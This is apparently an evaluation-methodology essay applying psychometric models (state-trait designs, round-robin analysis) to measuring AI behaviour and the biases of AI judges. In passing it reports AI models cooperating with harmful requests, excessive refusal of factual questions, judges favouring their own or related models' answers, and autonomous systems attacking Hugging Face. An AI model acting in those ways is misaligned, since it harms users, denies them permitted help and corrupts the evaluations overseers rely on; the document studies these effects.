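| A deployment context, such as a coding tool | Not if the evaluator chose it | Fixed condition |
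| A day with different serving conditions | Only if conditions come and go without a pattern | Occasion, or a fixed condition if the cause is known |
| A model version | No, because the change lasts | New target, or a change in the trait |

Sampling noise counts as error only if the two halves of the test use separate answers. If a judge scores two rubric questions on the same answer, one unlucky sample lowers both scores, and the noise looks like occasion specificity. Long agent runs have a similar problem, because a random choice near the start can affect everything that follows. An evaluator who wants to treat such choices as noise should take the two halves from separate runs.

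Conversations fit the theory best. If each system has its own conversations, the state residual includes both the effect a conversation would have on any system (C) and the effect specific to the system in it (SC). If the evaluator replays the same conversations with every system, C is the same for all of them and does not affect the correlations.

Conversations are not independent if a product remembers earlier ones. In studies of people, the first occasion is often qualitatively different from later ones because participants are still getting used to the procedure. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* suggests this as one reason the factor for an occasion sometimes collapses. An AI system that keeps notes on its users might also get used to a test, though a system without memory can't.

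Serving conditions are harder to classify because faults can last for days or weeks. An evaluator who compared Sonnet 4 with other models on 30 and 31 August 2025 would have encountered Anthropic's routing error on both days and counted its effect as part of Sonnet 4's trait. Choosing test days at random over several months would make this mistake less likely.

A model update also differs from a passing state, because an update that stays in place affects every later occasion. The revised theory allows traits to change, since it defines them for a person at a particular time. If some systems are updated between the two test days, the correlation between days will fall and the evaluator will overestimate occasion specificity. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping the version fixed, or by recording the version and treating each one as a separate target.

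An evaluator who has only one AI system cannot calculate consistency. The evaluator can still estimate how much the system's behaviour varies between occasions by checking whether scores on the two halves of the test rise and fall together over many days.

### When to treat contexts as fixed

Tinhof and Mayer define *fixed situations* as ones that the researcher specifies in advance, that are not interchangeable and that are comparable for everyone. An evaluator should treat contexts as fixed when the question is about those specific contexts, such as whether a system flatters people more in private chat than in a coding tool. An evaluator who draws many contexts at random from a list and wants to generalise to the whole list can treat the contexts as random.

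When every target meets the same fixed situations, we can separate a situation's general effect from its effect on one target. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* gives an example with the anxiety scores of three people in three situations. The overall average is 5.9. The third situation's average is 1.4 points higher, and the second person's average is 0.2 points lower. Together these predict a score of 7.1 for that person in that situation, but the actual score is 5, so the interaction between person and situation is −2.1. Repeating the same situations on other occasions would show how much of that interaction is lasting and how much is chance.

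Suppose the evaluator gives the half-tests to every system in chat and in a coding tool, on two days in each context. The halves correlate at 0.75 when given on the same day in the same context, 0.60 on different days in the same context, and 0.40 on different days in different contexts.

| Part of the score | Share of variance | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting in both contexts | 0.40 | 0.40 |
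| Lasting, but only in one context | 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.40 |
| Specific to the day | 0.15 | 0.75 − 0.60 |
| Random error | 0.25 | 1 − 0.75 |

If the evaluator had tested chat on one day and the coding tool on the other, they would have had only the 0.75 and the 0.40. The 0.20 would then have looked like part of a temporary state, even though it returns whenever someone uses that context. A developer could look for the cause of the 0.20 in the product, whereas a daily fluctuation may disappear before anyone can investigate it.

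Tinhof and Mayer illustrate a model with fixed situations, repeated occasions and several methods. In their study, 425 people described their personalities both offline and online, on two occasions about 11 days apart. The model gives each person a separate trait for each situation, and the correlation between those traits measures how far behaviour generalises across situations. It generally needs 300 to 500 participants, far more than the number of distinct AI systems most evaluators can test. It is also unsuitable for interchangeable raters, such as a panel of users, so it can't replace LST-COM for them.

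### State and trait in Reddit users

Personality questionnaires mostly measure traits. In *Exploring Occasion Specificity in the Assessment of DSM-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits*, 611 people completed a questionnaire three times at two-month intervals. On average, 79.5% of the variance was stable across occasions and 7.7% was specific to the occasion. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, report nearly the reverse for Reddit posts, with 72–74% of the variance within people. The Reddit figure describes human writers and is not an estimate of how much AI systems vary.

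Harry and colleagues took three posts from each of 1,667 users, each from a different subreddit (a discussion forum on one subject). GPT-4o scored every post on 26 personality traits, values, motives and attitudes to risk, using features extracted by two different tools. The researchers call the entire within-person share of variance "occasion specificity", but it also includes random error, which may be large. For the same trait, scores based on the two tools' features correlated at only 0.06 on average.

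The calculation also overstated the differences between people. The average of three random numbers has a third of the variance of one, so pure noise would appear to put 25% of the variance between people ((1/3) / (1/3 + 1)). The reported shares were 26% and 28%. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their between-person figure is probably too high. With this many people, noise would put all 26 dimensions close to 25%, contrary to their argument that it would have produced more varied results.

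Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, corrected the calculation for five personality traits and found that about 1% of the variance came from differences between people. The remaining 99% could be state or error. Some of it seems to depend on context, since both methods gave posts on a personal-finance forum higher scores for security and achievement, as predicted. But GPT-4o did all the scoring and may have been reacting to the topic, in which case its reaction would be counted as the writer's state.

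### Personas and user profiles

Harry and Feng argue that identity is a state, not a fixed attribute. A person may act as an employee in a meeting and as a friend at dinner, and follow different norms in each. But a *persona*, the written profile a language model acts out when it simulates someone, usually stays the same in every situation. To test the consequences, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 simulate the Reddit users in three ways.

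| Who produced the behaviour | Share of variance between people or personas |
|---|---|
| Human Reddit users | 1% |
| AI with a fixed persona | 91% |
| AI with a fixed persona and the subreddit's name | 80% |
| AI with an identity chosen to suit the subreddit | 28% |

The last figure averages very uneven results, from −25% for neuroticism to 59% for conscientiousness. A corrected estimate can be negative when the true share is small. Part of the gap between 1% and 91% may be a difference in measurement error, because GPT-4o inferred the humans' traits from single posts, while the AI-simulated people gave ratings directly, probably with much less noise.

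The targets in the three AI results are personas played by one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The results show that the model kept its personas distinct across situations, but they don't measure how consistent it is compared with other models.

Harry and Feng also prove that a fixed persona cannot reproduce how a particular person departs from others of the same type in a given situation. The proof assumes that neither the persona nor the choice of situation contains extra information about those departures. In the experiment, the average correlation with these departures was below 0.03 for all three simulations. The test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more, so it could not show whether changing the identity helped.

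The earlier Reddit study included two experiments on AI systems. Harry and colleagues gave three language models 127 questions, either with no user profile or with one of six profiles, such as a distressed or driven user. Adding a profile changed the answers, but the differences in answers between profiles were not statistically significant.

The other experiment tested *reward models*, which score answers during language model training and so act as observers. Three of them scored identical answers under the different profiles. Compared with no profile, the distressed user's profile raised one reward model's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered another's by 1.12. The same answer can't suit a distressed user both better and worse than other users, so at least one of these shifts is observer bias. The reward model whose scores fell by 1.12 also gave scores 1.02 lower for the driven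 user, which suggests that it was reacting mainly to the presence of a profile.

### PTCBENCH

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models from 2024 and 2025 and two agent frameworks built on one of them. Each system completed a personality questionnaire under neutral conditions and again in 12 imagined contexts. Six were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as marriage or unemployment. These contexts are fixed conditions because the researchers chose them and used them for every system.

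Some changes were large. On scales with a maximum of 60, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6 after an imagined divorce. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14. These figures may be unreliable, however, because a summary table lists Claude's average change after divorce as only 0.071.

It is also unclear whether these changes reflect context-dependence in ordinary use. The second prompt told the model to "immerse yourself fully in this situation" and included the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers. A model could follow that instruction by playing a divorced person, yet behave as usual when a user mentions a divorce.

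Yu and colleagues ran each assessment three times with different random seeds. The intraclass correlation between single runs ranged from 0.67 to 0.96 under neutral conditions. These repeats measure sampling noise, so they don't show whether a model would give the same answers next week. The researchers also re-ran assessments whose results varied too much, which makes the models look more stable than they were.

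To measure consistency and occasion specificity with PTCBENCH, an evaluator would need to repeat the neutral condition and every context on several days and keep the unstable runs. The second prompt should leave out the earlier answers and the instruction telling the model to immerse itself. If observers also rated the model's behaviour on added tasks, their ratings would show whether its questionnaire answers predict what it does.

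## Analysing AI models that judge one another

In many evaluations, AI models score one another's answers, so each model is both an observer and a target. Psychologists have a method for separating these roles when people in a group rate one another. It can also show whether an AI judge favours its own answers or those of related models.

### The social relations model

The psychologists David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the *social relations model* in the late 1970s. It suits a *round robin*, in which everyone in a group rates everyone else. With a single context, the equation for a report reduces to

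Y = μ + O + S + SO + e

Kenny calls the judge effect (O) the perceiver or actor effect, and he calls SO the *relationship effect*. *Social Relations Modeling Information* (Kenny, 1998) uses trust as an example. Sandy may be trusting in general (O), people in general may trust Mark (S), and Sandy may trust Mark even more than those two tendencies predict (SO).

Suppose four AI models rate one another but not themselves. The mean rating is 5, the judge effects are +1, 0, 0 and −1, and the target effects are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. There are no relationship effects or errors yet.

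| Judge | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.83 |
| Model 2 | 5.5 | | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.83 |
| Model 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | | 4.5 | 5.17 |
| Model 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | | 4.17 |
| Average received | 5.17 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 4.83 | 5.00 |

Model 1's average gives an estimated judge effect of +0.83, but the true value is +1. The estimate is low because Model 1 is a better target than average and doesn't rate itself, so the targets it rates are slightly worse than average. Similarly, Models 3 and 4 are equally good targets, but Model 4 receives higher ratings because it is the harshest judge and doesn't rate itself.

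In general, a model's average given is μ + O − S/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, and its average received is μ + S − O/(n − 1). Solving these two equations for O gives the standard round-robin formula, which Hayashi, Kimura and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Role of Big Five Personality Traits in Audio-Visual Rapport Estimation*, applied to groups of four friends:

O = [(n − 1)² / (n(n − 2))] × G + [(n − 1) / (n(n − 2))] × R − [(n − 1) / (n − 2)] × M

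G is the average the model gives, R the average it receives and M the average of all the ratings. Swapping G and R gives S. For Model 1, the formula recovers the true judge effect:

O = 9/8 × 5.83 + 3/8 × 5.17 − 3/2 × 5 = +1.00

The correction matters when an evaluator asks whether better models are stricter judges. Among the 12 models in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), the average score a model gave correlated at −0.685 with the score it received from its peers. Some of this correlation is built into raw averages, because a good model never rates itself, which lowers the average score it gives. With 12 models, that average drops by only one eleventh of the model's target effect, so this probably explains little of the correlation unless the models differ far more in quality than in severity.

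### Favouritism and random error

Now suppose Models 2 and 3 belong to the same family, and Model 2 gives Model 3 a 5.7 instead of a 4.5. The relationship effect is what remains of a rating after subtracting the mean, the judge effect and the target effect:

SO = 5.7 − 5.1 − 0.3 − (−0.2) = +0.5

The favouritism was 1.2 points, but the formula assigns only 0.5 of it to the pair. It attributes 0.3 to leniency by Model 2, 0.3 to better performance by Model 3 and 0.1 to a higher overall mean. With ten models, the formula would assign 79% of the favouritism to the pair, compared with 42% here. An evaluator who suspected this pair in advance could leave out the pair's rating and predict it from the other eleven. The prediction is 4.5, which reveals the full 1.2 points.

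With only one rating per pair, the 0.5 could also be random error, because that single rating contains both SO and e. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, separates them by measuring the same thing twice, either in two ways or at two times. The part of the leftover that appears both times is the relationship effect, and the rest is error. An AI judge should score new answers to new prompts the second time, because if it scores the same answers again, a lasting reaction to one odd answer will look like a bias towards the model that wrote it.

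A judge's average over a few targets still contains some relationship effects and error, which also make judges seem to differ in severity more than they do. In Kenny's example with six people, the estimated judge effects have a variance of 1.772, which the correction for group size reduces by 0.466 to 1.306.

Two further correlations can help identify favouritism. *Generalised reciprocity* is the correlation between judge and target effects, and shows whether lenient judges receive high scores. *Dyadic reciprocity* shows whether a model that especially favours another is especially favoured in return. Favouritism within families should produce positive dyadic reciprocity, but any two models with similar styles could also produce it.

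### Family preference

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models from 2024. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. Each family's answers came from a different model than its judge, so no judge saw its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues compared the support that each family received from its own judge with the support it received from the other three judges. The more obvious measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, includes S as well as SO, so a judge from a strong family looks biased just for recognising good answers.

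| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Difference | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 0 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally, although the obvious measure makes Qwen seem strongly biased and Yi not at all. The better comparison works here because each judge has to divide one point between two answers, so no judge can be lenient overall. If the judges had given marks out of ten, an evaluator would also have had to subtract each judge's overall leniency (O).

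A judge might favour models from its own family because it recognises real strengths that other judges miss. To check this, the researchers added human verdicts to their statistical model as a measure of quality. The estimated family preference barely changed, rising from 0.370 to 0.382 on a log-odds scale. However, the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the items, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

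Familiarity may explain much of the preference. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because related models may resemble each other in other ways.

Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random guessing would change it in half, so some judges were systematically favouring answers because of their position. The researchers counted these reversals as ties, which removes the position effect but also any family preference in those pairs, so the true preference may be larger than the measured one.

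### Self-ratings and self-preference

The standard model leaves out self-ratings because they may combine ordinary judging with a special attitude towards oneself. An evaluator can estimate O and S from the other ratings, then use them to predict each self-rating:

self-preference = self-rating − (μ + O + S)

In the first example, Model 1 should give itself 5 + 1 + 0.5 = 6.5. If it gives itself 7.5, its self-preference is 1 point. Comparing the 7.5 with the average score it gives others would suggest a self-preference of 1.67 points, but 0.67 of that is deserved because Model 1 is better than the others. Comparing the 7.5 with the average score others give Model 1 would suggest 2.33 points, but 1.33 of that is Model 1's general leniency. A biased judge can also look fair because, as *Play Favorites* (2025) points out, self-preference may cancel the gap when the judge's own answers are worse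 than the others.

*CyclicJudge* published scores that five models gave themselves and one another on MT-Bench, the set of chat questions, on a scale of 1 to 10. Applying the round-robin formula to those averages gives:

| Model | Judge effect (O) | Target effect (S) | Predicted self-rating | Actual self-rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.84 | +0.60 | 9.52 | 9.88 | +0.36 |
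| GPT-5.2 | −0.68 | +0.48 | 7.87 | 8.67 | +0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.36 | +0.47 | 8.19 | 8.52 | +0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.67 | −0.26 | 8.48 | 8.71 | +0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.46 | −1.29 | 6.33 | 8.02 | +1.69 |

All five models rated themselves higher than predicted. Qwen's difference is the largest, but it is weak evidence of self-preference because Qwen rated all five models between 7.87 and 8.02. The predictions assume that all judges respond equally strongly to quality, but Qwen does not. A judge that barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones will seem to favour itself whenever its own answers are poor. Better models also show little sign of being stricter, since Gemini is both the highest-rated model and the most lenient judge.

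*CyclicJudge*'s own analysis treats one target at a time, so its judge variance combines O and SO, including self-preference. These are the ranges across the five targets on MT-Bench:

| Source of variance in a single score | Range |
|---|---|
| Question | 0.39–1.53 |
| Repeated answers to the same question | 0–0.27 |
| Judge | 0.34–0.95 |
| Remainder, including judges' reactions to particular questions | 0.56–1.49 |

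Averaging over 80 questions shrinks every part of the variance except the part due to the judge. With one judge and one answer per question, the choice of judge therefore accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score. The study recommends rotating the judges through the questions. It also calls this a round robin, although the models need not judge each other. With five judgements per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of simulations with rotation and in 51% with a single judge.

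### Self and other labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, 30 times. Each model then rated all 300 selections three times on a scale of 1 to 7, without knowing which model had made each one.

Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher, on average, than the other judges' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so their quality probably explains much of the gap. At the other extreme, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own selections 0.90 points lower than the others'.

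The researchers then controlled for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections. If they assumed self-preference was the same for every judge, it was 0.18 points and statistically significant. When they added a *random slope*, which lets self-preference vary between judges, the estimate stayed at 0.18 but the 95% interval widened to include zero (−0.08 to 0.44). The average was no longer significant, though a moderate self-preference remains possible.

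Self-preference varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. If it follows a normal distribution, about a third of such judges would mark their own work down. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between selections, as Qwen did with models on MT-Bench. Excluding these two judges reduced the average self-preference under the simpler analysis to 0.003.

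Labels had a clearer effect. In a second experiment, the researchers told each judge that a selection was either its own or from another language model, and the label was false half the time. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of the selection's true source. All ten judges rated selections labelled as their own higher. Compared with their blind ratings, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "other" label.

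The effect depended on what the judges were rating. When they scored research proposals from 1 to 10, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.20 points but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. An evaluator running a round robin should therefore remove authorship labels, because otherwise the labels may account for part of the relationship effects.

### Why two laboratories are too few

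In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers four OpenAI models and two Claude models. A Claude-based agent held thousands of simulated conversations with them, and a Claude-based judge scored the results, usually without seeing which model it was judging. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more with harmful requests.

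OpenAI (2025) ran different tests on the same six models. The Claude models were good at prioritising system instructions over user requests, but they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training). In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

It would be tempting to treat each laboratory as a judge and look for self-preference, but two judges cannot reveal it. Without self-ratings, the round-robin formula divides by n − 2, which is zero. Kenny requires groups of at least four. Adding self-ratings gives four numbers, but these are still not enough. Suppose Laboratory 1 gives its own models a 7 and the other's a 5, while Laboratory 2 gives both a 6. (These figures are invented.) Each row below explains all four ratings equally well:

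| Laboratory 1's self-preference | Laboratory 2's self-preference | Real advantage of Laboratory 1's models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

Testing more models from each laboratory does not separate bias from a real difference, because all of one laboratory's models could be better by the same amount. Comparisons between models from one developer are safer, since a laboratory's general bias for or against that developer cancels out. For example, Anthropic found that o3 resisted misuse better than GPT-4o, and both are OpenAI models.

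The two laboratories also tested the models in different contexts. Anthropic used software built for Claude, in which GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. It tested Claude without extended reasoning, whereas OpenAI usually switched it on. OpenAI reused some attack prompts its testers had developed against its own models, which may have different weaknesses from Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. A round robin would need at least four laboratories to score the same transcripts with the same rubric.

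*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a proposed second agreement that would have given OpenAI and Anthropic API access to each other's commercial models. The agreement collapsed at the contract stage, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026).

### Related models and repeated contexts

Kenny's model treats the people in a group as random draws from a population. AI models come from a few developers and often share training data or methods, so they are not independent draws. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, compared four judges' average scores across nine prompting strategies. The two Qwen judges correlated at 0.82, while no other pair exceeded 0.41. In a round robin of these four models, the Qwen judges would supply two of the three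 ratings for each non-Qwen model, so nearly the same opinion would count twice. Errors shared by all the judges, like those in Kohli's panel, would become part of S.

A round robin in one context also can't measure context-dependence, because it can't separate C from the mean, SC from S, or CO from O. Suppose the four models in the example rated one another in chat and then again on coding tasks. If Model 1's target effect is +0.5 in chat but −0.5 in coding, its S over the two contexts is 0, and its SC is +0.5 in chat and −0.5 in coding. An evaluator with only the chat ratings would have mistaken the +0.5 for Model 1's disposition.

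Repeating the round robin in several contexts restores C, SC and CO to the equation. Repeating the ratings within each context also separates SCO (a judge's slant towards one target in one context) from e. *CyclicJudge* provides a real example, because its five models also judged one another on MindEval, a set of simulated mental-health conversations scored from 1 to 5.

| | MT-Bench (1–10) | MindEval (1–5) |
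|---|---|---|
| Claude's target effect | +0.47 (third) | +0.68 (first) |
| Gemini's judge effect | +0.84 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.2's self-rating minus prediction | +0.80 | −0.06 |
| Claude's self-rating minus prediction | +0.33 | +1.17 |

The benchmarks use different scales, so the sizes of the differences are not directly comparable, but the changes in rank and sign are informative. The formula leaves out self-ratings, so Claude's rise to first place doesn't depend on its own. Three of the four other judges ranked it first on MindEval, compared with one of the four on MT-Bench. Gemini went from lenient to slightly severe relative to the other judges, and GPT-5.2's apparent self-preference disappeared. A correction for severity or self-preference estimated on one benchmark could therefore make scores on another less accurate.

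Repeating the round robin does not reveal whether all the judges have changed their standards in the same way or share a bias against one model's code, so the evaluator still needs anchor items in each context.

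## Deciding which design can be run on the data at hand

Evaluators usually have one AI system to explain, or a few dozen that share developers and training methods. Most of the designs described so far can work with a single system. Round robins need at least four, and factor and state-trait models need far more because each system counts as only one subject, as a person does in a psychology study.

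### What each design needs

The second column gives the smallest workable number of targets, contexts and observers per context.

| Design | Smallest grid | Repeats | Transcripts and expert labels | Who could run it | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of settings and versions | 1 × 2 × 0 | None | Neither, but needs build and routing records | Developer; users in part | Known changes to the system from other causes |
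| Re-rating | 1 × 1 × 2 | Some transcripts twice | Transcripts; labelled anchor items help | Anyone with transcripts, including public ones | Observers' standards from the system's behaviour |
| Re-running | 1 × 2 × 1 | One run per prompt for an average, many for one incident | Original prompts | Developer; outsiders with API access, in part | Context from an observer's general severity |
| Toggling signs of a test | 1 × 2 × 1 | Hundreds of runs | The evaluator's own transcripts | Anyone with API access | Reactivity from other effects of context |
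| Crossed grid | 1 × 2 × 2 | Many transcripts per cell | Transcripts from every context | Developer, or evaluators who exchange transcripts | Context, severity and their interaction |
| Random audit | 1 × 2 × 1 | None | Transcripts and labels from every context | Developer | Behaviour from complaint habits and judge error |
| Several judges without correct answers | 1 × 1 × 3 | None | Transcripts; some labels to detect shared errors | Anyone with transcripts | Judge error from the true rate, if errors are independent |
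| Overlapping complaint channels | 1 × 1 × 2 | None | Matched reports | Developer | Reported from unreported faults, if channels are independent |
| Round robin | 4 × 1 × 4 | A second round with new answers | The models' answers | Anyone with API access | Quality, severity and favouritism |
| Factor model | About 100 × 1 × 2 | Several questions per trait | Scores only | Researcher with public data, if several observers scored every system | The observers' shared view from each one's own |
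| State-trait model | About 100 × 1 × 1 | Two half-tests on each of two days | Scores only | Developer or well-funded researcher | Lasting from passing behaviour |

### How many systems a factor model needs

Factor models work from correlations across systems, which are imprecise when there are few systems. If two observers' scores correlate at 0.5, Fisher's standard formula gives these 95% intervals:

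| Number of systems | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 25 | 0.13 to 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.41 to 0.58 |

With 25 systems, the observers might share anywhere from 13% to 75% of their variance. Reading more transcripts from each system makes the scores more reliable but adds no systems, so this interval stays wide.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 models from 17 developers answer 300 questions about their own behaviour, 30 times each. Each model also answered 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each. Three AI judges rated all 2,500 of these answers, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The models, the people and the AI judges are therefore three kinds of observer in the study.

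Averaged over five traits, the people's ratings correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.51, but with the models' self-reports at only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The exception was verbosity, a tendency to add disclaimers and unrequested offers, where self-reports correlated with the people's ratings at 0.40 (interval −0.18 to 0.70). Contreras calculates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40.

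Responsiveness, or how far a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, shows why 25 AI models are too few for a factor model. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings, which correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings. If one common factor explained all the agreement, self-reports should correlate with people's ratings at no less than the product of these correlations, about 0.31. The actual correlation was 0.18, which suggests that the AI judges and the self-reports share something that people's ratings lack. But the interval for the shortfall includes zero, so Contreras could not rule out a single factor. An evaluator would have to settle whether one factor is enough before dividing the ratings into finer components.

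The 25 models are also related, since four developers supplied 12 of them. When Contreras repeated the factor analysis without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.611, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.95 counts as equivalent. If each developer's models were near copies of one another, the study would in effect have 17 systems, and the interval around a correlation of 0.5 would widen to 0.03–0.79.

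The self-reports also came from a questionnaire and the ratings from open conversation, so observer and context varied together. Testing more systems would not have fixed this. Contreras acknowledges that a model may adopt a survey-taking persona. But the people and the AI judges rated the same answers, so context cannot explain the differences between their ratings.

Public leaderboards cover more models, but their scores may partly reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted factor models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard and found a dominant factor that seemed to represent model size. Observers' reports could have the same problem. If larger models make fewer mistakes, every observer may rate them as more honest, and the "honesty" factor will partly measure size. In Kearns's alternative, size predicts a model's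 capabilities, which in turn predict its scores. Where developers publish model size, an evaluator could add it to a statistical model of observers' reports in the same way.

### Scenarios, users and checkpoints as units

An evaluator with one system can easily collect 300 scenarios and fit a factor model to them instead. The calculation is the same, but the evaluator is then answering a different question.

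| Unit | What the observers' shared factor describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Which situations bring out the fault | Whether this system is worse than others |
| Users | Whose conversations go badly | Whether the cause is what they ask or how the system treats them |
| Checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) | How the behaviour changes with training | Whether separately trained systems differ in the same way |

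When the units are scenarios, the shared factor measures context-dependence, which may be what the evaluator wants to know in a dispute about one product.

When the units are users and each user rates only their own conversations, an analyst cannot separate how severely a user rates from what happened in that user's conversations. To separate the two, outside observers would have to rate several conversations from each user.

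A hundred checkpoints from one training run are more like repeated measurements of one system than a hundred separate systems. If flattery and coding skill both rise steadily during training, they will correlate across checkpoints even if they are unrelated. Correlating the changes between consecutive checkpoints removes most of this shared trend, but those changes may be small compared with the error in the scores.

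### Agreement across systems and within one

Judges who agree well about a set of systems can still agree poorly about any one of them. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight chatbots encourage a user's growing emotional attachment. An AI model played four users under five conditions, one of them a control without emotional pressure. Five trials of each combination produced 800 conversations. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals.

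Across all 800 conversations, the judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80. Within a single chatbot, the correlation averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to *range restriction*, the fall in a correlation when the things being compared differ little. Let B be the variance in scores due to real differences between chatbots, W the variance due to real differences between one chatbot's conversations, and E the variance due to a judge's errors. If the errors are independent and equally large for every chatbot, then

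agreement across chatbots = (B + W) / (B + W + E)

agreement within one chatbot = W / (W + E)

If the rank correlations are treated as ordinary ones, a split of 62% of the variance for B, 18% for W and 20% for E would produce the figures of 0.80 and 0.47. The judges would be making the same errors in both cases, but they would have less real variation to agree on within one chatbot. In the study, agreement was lowest for the chatbots whose scores varied least. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the two judges gave the closest scores on average but had the second-lowest rank correlation.

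An evaluator who wants to know whether one system behaves differently between contexts should therefore look at how well judges agree on differences within that system. The judges in CoMPASS ranked the chatbots almost identically (0.98), but disagreed about how individual chatbots responded to pressure. They reached different verdicts in ten of 24 tests of whether a particular kind of pressure raised the matching score, and found opposite effects in seven.

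The judges also used the scale differently. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52.4% of replies as 0, while GPT-5.2 scored only 8.9% as 0. GPT-5.2's scores therefore started higher in the control conversations, which left less room for pressure to raise them. Without human ratings, the study can't show which judge was closer to the truth. But Singh and colleagues released the transcripts and recorded the model versions, so a researcher with no special access could have people re-rate a sample.

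### Working with incomplete data

If privacy rules prevent an auditor from reading users' conversations, the developer can run the auditor's AI judge on its own servers and return only the number of flags in each cell of the grid. The auditor can mix in anchor transcripts to check that the judge ran as intended, but still has to trust the developer's sampling.

Logs that a company has filtered can create a false context effect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 private chats contain a fault, and a privacy filter removes 30 of those and 95 of the others. The fault rate in the remaining logs is 20 / 875, or 2.3%. If coding sessions have the same true rate of 5% but are not filtered, the system will seem to behave worse when coding. An evaluator who knows that the filter removed 125 chats can calculate that the true rate in private chats lies between 2% and 14.5%. The evaluator should therefore ask how many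 conversations each filter removed in each context.

A provider may also change a model without announcing it. To detect this, an evaluator can send the same test prompts every day and score the answers by a fixed rule. With 200 prompts a day, the evaluator has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% between two days. This check would miss faults that affect few requests, such as Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, which initially affected 0.8% of requests, or one or two in 200.

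When observers share few transcripts, the difference in their standards is uncertain. Suppose two observers disagree on 10% of the transcripts they share, and one flags 8 percentage points more of them than the other. The 95% margin of error on that difference is ±8.5 points with 50 shared transcripts, ±4.2 with 200 and ±1.9 with 1,000.

To decide where to spend money, Messing recommends a small pilot that tests every combination of the factors that will vary in the full study. In the safety data, where the choice of judge mattered most, using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the one-judge, one-wording design and cut the standard error by only another 5%. On the exam benchmark MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, most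 of the variance came from the questions, so repeating each question left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget according to the pilot.

Expert time can be scarcer than computing. After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports, three outside researchers investigated on site for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Evaluators who delegate reading to agents should estimate the agents' errors as they would for any other AI judge.

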